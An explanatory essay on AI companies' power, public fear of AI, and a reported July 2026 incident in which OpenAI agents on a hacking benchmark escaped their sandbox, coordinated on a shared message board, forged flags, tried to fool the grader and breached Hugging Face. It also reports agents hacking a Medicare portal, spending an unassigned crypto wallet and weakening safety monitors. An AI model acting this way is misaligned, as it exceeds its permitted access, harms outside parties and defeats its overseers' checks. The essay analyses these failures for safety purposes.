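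Palihapitiya's more general charge was that a slowdown would help whoever is ahead. The leading company gains the most from a rule that slows everyone down, and it can easily meet a safety standard if it already works that way. Karpf (2026) made this case in more detail in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He argued that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei wrote, with two profitable quarters in a row and talk of a $30 trillion market, and that every one of the proposals would benefit the company. Karpf believed that Amodei's concern was genuine but came second to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

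Amodei had written in the essay that Anthropic's support for regulation had already brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage. He also acknowledged the companies' commercial interests, writing that coordinated pacing would give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This assurance is a sensible way to get competitors to sign up, but it also confirms that he was not asking Anthropic to give up its position.

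Amodei asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. The same day, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's public policy chief, called for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block the most advanced ones, including Anthropic's own, if they proved unsafe. Karpf therefore went too far when he wrote that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. His narrower complaint still holds, because the company was asking for rules that resembled its existing practice.

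Anthropic's interest in a slowdown also does not settle whether one is needed. Coxon had just resigned from the company, and he was ready to go further than Amodei.

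## The fear that AI companies will hold too much power

Palihapitiya had accused Anthropic of wanting enormous power for itself. At Dreamforce, Altman treated this as a danger with AI companies in general, saying that a few of them could sway the economy and push a worldview on people.

This danger differs from that of misaligned AI, because a company could dictate terms to everybody else with a model that does exactly what the company intends. Better alignment would make the model more useful for that purpose, because it would follow the company's instructions more reliably. Altman mentioned an extreme case at a summit in India in February, when he said that people did not yet know how to think about superintelligence "aligned with dictators in totalitarian countries", according to the transcript in dig.watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026).

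### Where the power could come from

The most basic source of AI companies' power is computing capacity. Developers have found that models improve fairly predictably with more chips, data and electricity, a pattern known as scaling laws. Computers became smaller and more widespread in the 1970s, but Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on a computer science blog, argues that AI is moving into ever larger data centres. Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Very few organisations can compete with that spending, and the others have to rent computing capacity.

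Altman said in India that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them, though he added that this could be wrong. If it is right, whoever owns the data centres will decide who can use most of that capacity. However, the four big spenders compete with one another, and two of them, Amazon and Microsoft, are better known for renting out computers than for their own frontier models. Power divided between companies that own data centres and companies that develop models is less dangerous than the same power in one company.

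Other firms could also come to depend on a company's models. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Altman envisions intelligence sold as a utility, like water or electricity. A business that has organised its work around one supplier's model is vulnerable to price rises, rule changes and outages. OpenAI's own staff experienced such an outage when Codex went down. In Cheeky Pint (2026), *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, host John Collison joked that everyone must have forgotten how to code. "Not all the way," Altman replied, but it had made people wonder what would happen if they could not code.

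Customers were already paying a lot for these models. Anthropic's latest reported annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $30 billion in April, compared with $25 billion for OpenAI, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic's accounting had inflated its figure by $8 billion. But revenue figures don't show how hard it would be for customers to leave. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are similarly capable, so a customer unhappy with one company could switch to the other. Switching would become harder once a firm had rebuilt its software, data access and compliance procedures around a particular model.

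The comparison with utilities is awkward for Altman because public regulators commonly limit what water and electricity companies may charge and require them to serve everyone. If AI becomes a utility, AI companies should arguably be under much more outside control than they were in September 2026.

The same popularity could give AI companies influence over what people believe. Altman said in India that more than 100 million people there used ChatGPT every week, over a third of them students. If a slight political slant in its answers changed the minds of a hypothetical one in a hundred of those users, that would be a million people in one country. The slant would also be hard to notice, because each user sees only their own conversations, whereas everyone who buys a newspaper sees the same front page.

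An AI could slant people's views without anyone at the company intending it. Altman worried more about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover, according to the introduction to *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, a Conversations with Tyler episode recorded in October 2025. Trusting a company's good intentions doesn't protect people from a slant that its staff don't know about.

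Public scepticism offers some protection. In a US poll from 29 July to 10 August, only 9% of respondents were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable and factual, and 49% had little or no confidence in it, according to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). But only 20% said it was easy to verify whether such information is accurate, and people who doubt an answer but cannot check it may well act on it anyway.

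Finally, governments can use the models, which can make both governments and AI companies more powerful. Windows on Theory describes growing military use of AI, and Platformer noted in April that the CIA had started using it to help analyse intelligence. Platformer also cited reporting that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, had made up to $24 million selling stock in Musk's xAI after the Pentagon struck deals with the company. Such holdings can give officials a financial interest in companies that the government is supposed to keep in check, whether or not they affect any decision.

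Governments also have power over AI companies. US export controls help determine which countries and firms can get the most advanced chips, as Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence* points out. A state that controls the chips and relies on the companies' models could end up sharing power with a few companies, leaving everyone else no better off.

### What Altman had said before

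Altman was less worried in 2025. In an interview that year with Tucker Carlson, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said he "used to worry a lot" about AI concentrating power in one or a few people or companies. By then he expected it to make people in general more capable, though he said his view might change again.

Altman's position had changed by February 2026, when he told the summit in India that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin". He said that people would need power as well as tools and wealth. He also said that sharing control means accepting that some things will go wrong to keep one thing from going "mega wrong", by which he meant permanent totalitarian control.

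In April, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, Altman wrote a blog post in which he called fear and anxiety about AI "justified". Platformer quotes another line, that the democratic process must remain "more powerful than companies". When Altman said at Dreamforce in September that the fear is reasonable and that company power is part of the problem, he was repeating points he had made at least five months earlier.

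OpenAI then made the idea company policy. "We will resist the potential of this technology to consolidate power," Altman wrote in *Our principles* (2026), published on 26 April. He added that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes, not only AI laboratories. In *Built for broad benefit*, published on 8 June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) said that a small number of institutions should not control most of AI's capability and gains. They also wanted an international organisation that would make it possible to slow frontier development when needed.

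By July, Altman was also using the idea in arguments about China and open models. According to *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026), he presented the AI race as one between democracies and authoritarians. That is separate from democratic control of AI companies, because the United States could win the race and still have one American company with far too much power.

His warnings also suited OpenAI commercially. Dresser's April memo accused Anthropic of exploiting fear and of wanting to leave AI to "a small group of elites". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, rejected that description of Anthropic and said OpenAI's leaders should stop caricaturing the company. Altman probably did not take up the theme just to support that sales pitch, since his February speech came before the memo.

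### The Senra interview

Altman developed the argument furthest on David Senra's podcast on 23 August. He said he feared that a handful of companies or people would control AI, leaving nobody else a say in how it changed society. He also feared that AI would escape human control. His new point was that fear of losing control of AI could itself lead to concentrated power, which SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) describes as a paradox.

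The argument is that people who are very frightened of a catastrophe want to protect the world from it, and so support restrictions that leave powerful AI with a few organisations. Altman paraphrased their conclusion as "We should trade off a lot of liberty for safety." He answered that people should "deeply control the future" and that society and the models should develop together.

Several outlets thought Altman was talking about Amodei. SiliconANGLE called the comments "almost certainly a thinly veiled reference" to him, and 凤凰网's *奥特曼：担心AI落入少数强权之手 有些人过于紧张* (2026), which relays Business Insider, thought this very likely. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* said only that people believed it. Altman does not name Amodei in any of the three.

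The reading is still plausible. Amodei wrote in June that Anthropic's Mythos model posed "very real risks" to cybersecurity, finance and critical infrastructure, and he wanted governments to do more. In July, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-source AI. Anthropic was the only frontier company that neither signed nor publicly supported it. But Altman spoke of "a lot of people", and Anthropic is not alone in wanting restrictions.

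TechRadar overstates Altman's view in saying that he thinks governments should not regulate AI. In India he had said that the world "urgently" needed regulation and safeguards, and the body that he and Pachocki proposed in June would restrict developers' liberty for the sake of safety. *Our principles* even allows for periods in which OpenAI gives people less "empowerment" in return for more resilience. Altman therefore accepts trading some liberty for safety, although he criticised that trade on the podcast, and disagrees about how much liberty to give up and who decides. This makes it less surprising that he backed Amodei's call to pace the frontier three weeks later. In October, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he and Anthropic still differed on regulation.

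### Asking for trust while warning about power

The claims that AI companies could become too powerful and that people should trust them don't strictly contradict each other, since someone can fear the power of an office and still trust the person who holds it. But Altman based his case for trust on the companies' intentions, while the fear he described is about what they would be able to do. A company with good intentions would still have that power under a later chief executive, or under the same one facing more pressure.

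A reasonable defence of his position has three parts. First, he is candid. He gives his critics something to quote by telling the public to fear companies like his own, and *Our principles* says that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny". Second, he wants to give as many people as possible access to the models, including "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth, so that a few people cannot keep the benefits to themselves. Third, he wants society to choose how the models behave, through democratic processes and public oversight.

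But none of this lets outsiders overrule OpenAI. A company can admit to a danger and carry on. OpenAI sets the terms of its customers' access and can change them. Wide access may even add to its power, because it gives the company more people who depend on it and whom it can influence.

Open-weight models are a partial exception, because the developer cannot take back copies that people have downloaded. OpenAI released two in 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, but its most powerful models remain closed. Having a copy of an older model also doesn't give people a say in what OpenAI trains next.

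Society's decisions would be the real check on OpenAI if they bound the company. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, argues that OpenAI has fought attempts to bind it. It lobbied against California's SB 1047, a bill on safety standards for frontier AI companies, which the governor later vetoed. It also lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act, and backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for serious harm its models helped to cause, as long as it published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly.

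Lobbying is part of democratic politics, as the columnist partly concedes, and a company can oppose a bad bill without opposing all regulation. But a check on power has to work when the powerful party disagrees with it. Altman's statements are good evidence that he takes the danger seriously, but they give little reason to think that anyone could stop OpenAI if he turned out to be wrong.

### What the public fears

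Americans were wary of AI well before Dreamforce. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that selected respondents at random, leaving out the many online polls that anyone can sign up for. All five found more negative than positive views. The table shows results from three of them, all from US adults.

| Pollster, dates (2026) | Sample | Subject of the question | Result | Source |
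|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | AI's effect on their day-to-day lives | 55% more harm than good, 34% more good | Roser |
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | AI's effect on jobs | 70% expect fewer | Quinnipiac University |
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | Companies' openness about how they use AI | 76% not transparent enough | The Decoder |
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | How more use of AI in daily life makes them feel | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited, 37% in between | Roser |
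| Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" | Roser |

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the youngest adults, Generation Z, were the most pessimistic about jobs. In the same poll, 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. In Pew's survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI.

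In September, Quinnipiac asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In response, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% said they were somewhat concerned. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could reasonably be somewhat concerned about it, so the 38% is the more informative figure, and it is still high.

*Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (Navigator Research, 2026) found that opinion of AI had improved by the start of October, when 46% of Americans viewed it favourably and 45% unfavourably, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. This result is more favourable than those of the other polls, perhaps because people can like a product they use every week and still worry about where it leads. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that,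 in the same month, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing "too fast".

There is less evidence about the companies themselves, but it points the same way. In a Time opinion piece, *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, Johnson (2026) writes that most American voters "don't trust the leaders of AI companies" to decide in society's best interests. In July polling in closely contested congressional districts, Navigator Research found that people disliked AI companies and their leaders and thought they had too much influence on lawmakers (*Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It*, 2026). Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes distrust of technology executives in surveys on both sides of the Atlantic.

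Large numbers of Americans thus fear AI, expect to lose jobs to it and distrust the companies that make it. The poll questions differ too much for a ranking of these three concerns. Expecting fewer jobs, for example, is a forecast, while concern about human survival is a feeling about a possibility. Pollsters measured the fear that Altman endorsed, that AI companies will have too much power, least directly. Navigator's finding about influence on lawmakers comes closest.

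People may also find the three fears hard to separate. On Collison's podcast in October, Altman said the industry's promises sound to the public like a new industrial revolution in which "I will have no job" and no control, choice or freedom over the future. He said the industry had not done a great job of explaining why the technology was worth its possible harms.

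## The claim that accidents cannot be avoided

Altman told Benioff that some accidents are unavoidable with new technology. The Hugging Face breach is a good test of this claim, because both companies published accounts of it and outside investigators read about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts.

### What OpenAI was testing

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. In each task, an agent must attack a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. During the tests, it turns off the filters that normally block such work, because refusals would make a model look less capable than it is.

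Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access. The sandboxes shared one indirect connection to the outside world, a service called Artifactory, from which agents could install software packages. OpenAI had set up Artifactory partly so that agents would not need to contact public websites themselves.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been answered correctly by any of the company's models. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and some tried riskier strategies as they reasoned longer.

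### From a shared note to an attack

The trouble had begun two months earlier, during training. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note for other agents in Artifactory, a package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory.

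In late June, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory. Their heavy use of it caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI's security team took the service offline, revoked the agents' access and blocked the weaknesses it had found. The company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

The next day, an agent that had judged its task impossible to solve legitimately started a new message board. More than 50 agents posted on it within a few hours, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises the inquiry by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The agents soon worked out how to produce flags without doing the tasks. Because the scoring program might detect this, they then looked for ways to fool it.

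Agents reached the internet again through another unknown flaw in Artifactory. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, might hold useful material. On 10 July, one agent found 14 sets of publicly exposed Hugging Face login credentials and shared them. Over the next three days, agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They went from running code on one machine to administrator-level control across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

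The attack gained the agents nothing, because most of them already had the correct flag and OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how they had obtained it.

Some agents recorded doubts. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope" but still treated it as a way to reach the goal. Others read the message board and refused to take part. Altman said at Dreamforce that nobody had taught the model not to do such things. That explanation looks incomplete, because at least some agents could tell that they were going beyond what was allowed.

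OpenAI also found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training then reinforced it. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a similar explanation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave in September. He wrote that when a scoring program misses a cheat, "it pays out anyway", and the model becomes more likely to cheat next time.

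### How many models took part

OpenAI's technical report shows that two models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Altman spoke of one older model, 钛媒体 of two models and Amodei of a swarm. An internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which Greenblatt estimates accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

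"Swarm" refers to the hundreds of agents that METR counted, most of them copies of the research model. On 19 July, agents running on a third model broke into OpenAI's own systems. The third model came from the same family as Astra but was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

"Older" is a poor description of the research model, which OpenAI had only begun training in this way in May or June. Some of the confusion probably comes from OpenAI's first statement (2026), which called it a "pre-release model" on 21 July. A week later, the company added that it had never intended to release the model.

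### Detection, damage and repair

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its AI-based monitoring system flagged the intrusion, and the company announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose models were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, while agents were breaking into its research systems. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and this overlap connected the two investigations. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

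The agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. Agents could also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), though OpenAI said no customer data was affected. METR and Redwood did not investigate the extent of the damage, so these figures depend on the two companies' own accounts.

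Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. Its staff had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the requests contained real attack commands, so the providers' safety filters blocked them. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines instead.

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests, locked away the research model and later paused some training. It now monitors the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

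### The Medicare portal and OpenAI's other cases

The breach also led OpenAI to search its old records, and it found more cases. One happened in Australia on 19 June, local time. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government tabled in parliament.

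The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese: "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". He made the breach public on 24 September, about two weeks after OpenAI first notified his government.

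The harm was small, but the case is in one way more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face. Agents in ExploitGym had instructions to attack software, so it is at least understandable that some attacked the wrong target. The agent in the Medicare case had an ordinary research task and started hacking when it could not get the data from a website.

OpenAI published six cases on 17 September, two days after Dreamforce, as Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. By 16 October, its disclosure page listed 19. Most were from May or June, with the earliest from January and the latest from 6 October.

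In one case, an internal model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers as correct, which is the kind of mistake Bengio described. In another case, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and spent money from it, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In the case from 6 October, one of the graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found. Later that month, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

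After the July breach, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during tests, Axios reported. OpenAI's longer list of accidents may partly reflect a more thorough search, so it is not good evidence that OpenAI is more accident-prone than its rivals.

### Why rare failures become near certain

Simple arithmetic supports Altman's claim. If an agent causes an accident in one run out of 100,000, a company that does a million runs should expect about 10 accidents, and its chance of having none is roughly 1 in 22,000. In general, if *p* is the chance of an accident in each run and *n* is the number of runs, the expected number of accidents is *np*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

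A much safer agent helps a great deal, but growth in use can cancel out the improvement. The figures below are illustrative.

| Chance of an accident per run | Number of runs | Expected accidents | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 million | 0.1 | about 9.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 billion | 100 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 billion | 0.1 | about 9.5% |

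A billion runs is a realistic number. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. Dividing the 19 published cases by those billions would make accidents look rarer than they are, because OpenAI has published only cases that it found, and a single case can involve hundreds of runs, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

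Attempts to cheat are far more common than accidents. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Mowshowitz cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat on its tests 7.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6%. Most attempts do no damage outside the test. But if about one run in ten includes an attempt, the accident rate depends heavily on how often containment fails. For only one run in 10 million to end in an accident, the sandbox and monitors could let through only one attempt in a million.

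The formula for at least one accident also assumes that runs are independent. In July they were not, because one agent's discovery on the message board became available to hundreds of others. When failures cluster like this, the same average number of accidents can mean longer quiet periods followed by much larger accidents. A company could take a quiet period as evidence that its agents are safe.

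### Normal accidents

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable because two features together make a system prone to disaster. One is interactive complexity, where parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, where one failure leads to the next so fast that people have little time to step in.

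In a system with both features, several small failures will eventually combine into a large one. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the structure of the system, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not solve the problem, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow also thought these systems were hard to manage, because complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, tight coupling requires strict central control, and an organisation can't fully have both.

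The Hugging Face breach fits the first half of the theory very well. OpenAI had meant Artifactory to limit agents' contact with the internet, but the agents used it to get out and to communicate. The attack combined several unknown flaws in two companies' systems with passwords that strangers had left exposed. That combination would have been hard to foresee.

The second half fits less well, because OpenAI could have stopped a benchmark at any time and lost little by doing so, whereas the operators of an overheating reactor cannot simply switch off the heat. OpenAI also had weeks to act. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Only the last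 stage, inside Hugging Face, went too fast for people to follow easily.

### The reply from high-reliability organisations

Starting in the 1980s, Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that seemed to run dangerous systems with very few serious accidents. Their examples included US Navy aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck. They concluded that how people organise the work can make a hazardous system much safer than one would expect from its technology.

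These organisations tend to have backups for important tasks, train constantly and treat small errors as signs of larger ones. In an emergency, whoever knows most about the problem takes charge, whatever their rank. This partly resolves the conflict Perrow described, because the same crew can follow strict procedures most of the time and improvise when it has to.

In a well-known story from this research, a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. He reported it, and the commanders diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day they commended him at a ceremony. OpenAI's staff had much stronger evidence of trouble on 27 June but let the test continue. The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know what the message board was or why it mattered, though colleagues had seen it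 weeks before.

The research has limits as a guide to AI. Carrier crews can practise on much the same equipment for years, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months. Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), compared the two theories using the history of US nuclear weapons and found a series of close calls that fitted Perrow's theory better. Some occurred in organisations that looked highly reliable from outside, so the absence of a disaster can be due to luck.

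Agents also differ from the parts in either theory because they can look for ways around a barrier. OpenAI's agents searched for gaps in their sandbox and told each other when they found one, whereas a faulty valve doesn't look for a way past the backup valve. Several imperfect barriers that together would protect well against random failures therefore protect less well against agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to solve this.

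### Which accidents a company can avoid

The Hugging Face breach may have been avoidable, even if a company running billions of agent tasks will plausibly have some accidents. OpenAI wrote that the breach "should never have occurred". The company already had chain-of-thought monitors on many training runs, but not on the tests involved in the breach. It calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

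That calculation is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the breach, but the basic criticism doesn't depend on it. Stephen Casper, an assistant professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Scientific American that monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions should be standard. OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the filters that stop a model from hacking, since it wanted to measure how well the model could hack, but a monitor that only alerts staff would not have spoiled that measurement.

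OpenAI made other choices that raised the risk. It trained the research model for persistence, gave it tasks that may have had no solution, and connected supposedly separate agents to one shared service. After the breach, OpenAI tested how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the instructions and software around the public ChatGPT could cut the rate more than 100-fold. In the table above, a 100-fold cut over a million runs reduces 10 expected accidents to a 9.5% chance of at least one. Forlini reported that OpenAI has also blocked models from the live internet during training and tests. How many accidents are "unavoidable" depends on decisions like these, including whether to run a particular model at all.

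The type of accident matters even more than the number. Hugging Face could rebuild its servers and replace its passwords, and both companies learned from the incident. It can be reasonable to accept some accidents of this kind if the technology is useful enough, though Hugging Face and the Australian government never agreed to bear the risk.

If people permanently lost control of an AI system, they could not repair the damage and do better next time. If each run of a system carries even a tiny fixed chance of an unrecoverable accident, enough runs make that accident almost certain, which counts against Altman's reassurance. The sensible response is to reduce the chance drastically, limit the number of runs or not run the system. Perrow drew a similar conclusion from his own theory. He would tolerate and improve some accident-prone technologies, but he wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear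 weapons because he thought their possible disasters outweighed their benefits.

Altman gave no way of telling which tests might lead to an unrecoverable accident, though he did not say that people should accept one. OpenAI did not expect a routine benchmark to end in an attack on another company, and similar behaviour in a more capable model could do far more damage. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the breach a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

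## Open accident reporting and the comparison with aviation

Since accidents are unavoidable, Altman argued, AI companies should learn from each one, as aviation has done. According to 赵, he credited the safety of air travel to a culture of reporting accidents, experience and federal agencies, and he wanted AI companies to report their own accidents just as openly. The News International reports that he cited the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as models.

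Altman had made a similar comparison in a 2024 television interview with Oprah Winfrey, when he said the government should work out how to test AI systems for safety "like we do for aircraft or new medicines", as Quartz reported. He was talking then about checks before release, whereas at Dreamforce he was talking about what should happen after something goes wrong.

The Wright brothers had the first aeroplane accident on the day of their first powered flight, and the first death followed in 1908. *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, an article by an air-safety researcher, reports more than 89,000 accidents worldwide since then and compares today's AI industry with aviation's early years.

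### How the US system works

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report something that went wrong, or nearly did, to the *Aviation Safety Reporting System*, which dates from 1976. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Analysts with aviation experience read each report, telephone the reporter if they need to know more, and remove anything that would identify the people involved. They then add the report to a public database and alert the FAA to urgent hazards. NASA has received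 more than two million reports.

The FAA also may not use these reports to penalise anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation from another source, it still waives the fine or suspension for anyone who reported the violation within ten days, did not commit it deliberately and has had no other violation in the past five years.

The NTSB investigates accidents and is independent of the FAA, whose rules or controllers may have contributed to a crash. Aircraft operators must notify the NTSB immediately, and it can inspect wreckage, take flight recorders and compel people to hand over evidence. The airline and the manufacturer supply experts, but the NTSB runs the inquiry and determines the probable cause. Nobody can use its conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies one less reason to fight over their wording.

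The NTSB cannot change rules itself. It makes recommendations, and the FAA must respond within 90 days and explain any refusal. The board's influence therefore depends heavily on what it publishes. NTSB official Warren Randolph stressed the need to share data in a November talk to a business aviation group, according to AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026).

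The FAA issues the binding orders. Its airworthiness directives require owners to inspect or repair a type of aircraft, and an aircraft that does not comply cannot legally fly. The FAA can also ground a whole fleet. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft of that type the next day.

### From the Colgan crash to new rules

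On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop slowed too much on its approach to Buffalo, New York. The control column shook to warn the pilots that the wings were about to lose lift. The captain should have lowered the nose to regain speed, but he pulled back on the column. The plane crashed into a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

The NTSB adopted its final report just under a year later. It named the captain's response as the probable cause and also criticised the crew's failure to monitor their speed and Colgan's procedures for flying in icy conditions. Its recommendations included better training in stall recovery. The victims' families campaigned for reform, and in August 2010 Congress ordered the FAA to write new rules.

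The FAA published limits on pilots' working hours in January 2012, and they took effect two years later. In 2013, it raised the flying experience required of most new airline co-pilots from 250 hours to 1,500 and issued a rule on stall training. Airlines had until March 2019, ten years after the crash, to comply with the training rule.

Even in aviation, a good investigation does not guarantee that every resulting rule fits the evidence. After the Colgan crash, the new stall training followed directly from what the NTSB found, but the 1,500-hour rule did not, because both pilots already had more than 1,500 hours.

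### The safety record

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra's *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) found that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, about a 39-fold drop. After the Colgan crash, US passenger airlines went almost 16 years without a crash that killed more than one person.

Reporting and investigation don't account for all of aviation's safety gains, because engines, navigation, cockpit warning systems and flight simulators improved over the same decades. But investigators often gave the reason for adopting a new device, so it is hard to separate their contribution from the technology's.

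The long run without a major crash ended on 29 January 2025, when an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found records of more than 15,000 occasions in about three years when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near that airport, including 85 when they had come extremely close. Reports prevent accidents only if somebody with the power to act takes them seriously. The FAA had the data to see the danger and had not acted on it. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake before the attack on Hugging Face.

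### The AI rules in December 2026

Some AI developers already have a legal duty to report accidents. The table compares the main laws with US aviation. "Grounding" a model here means ordering a company to stop offering or running it.

| | US aviation | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Yes | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
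| Who must report | Aircraft operators | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models | Providers of models with "systemic risk" |
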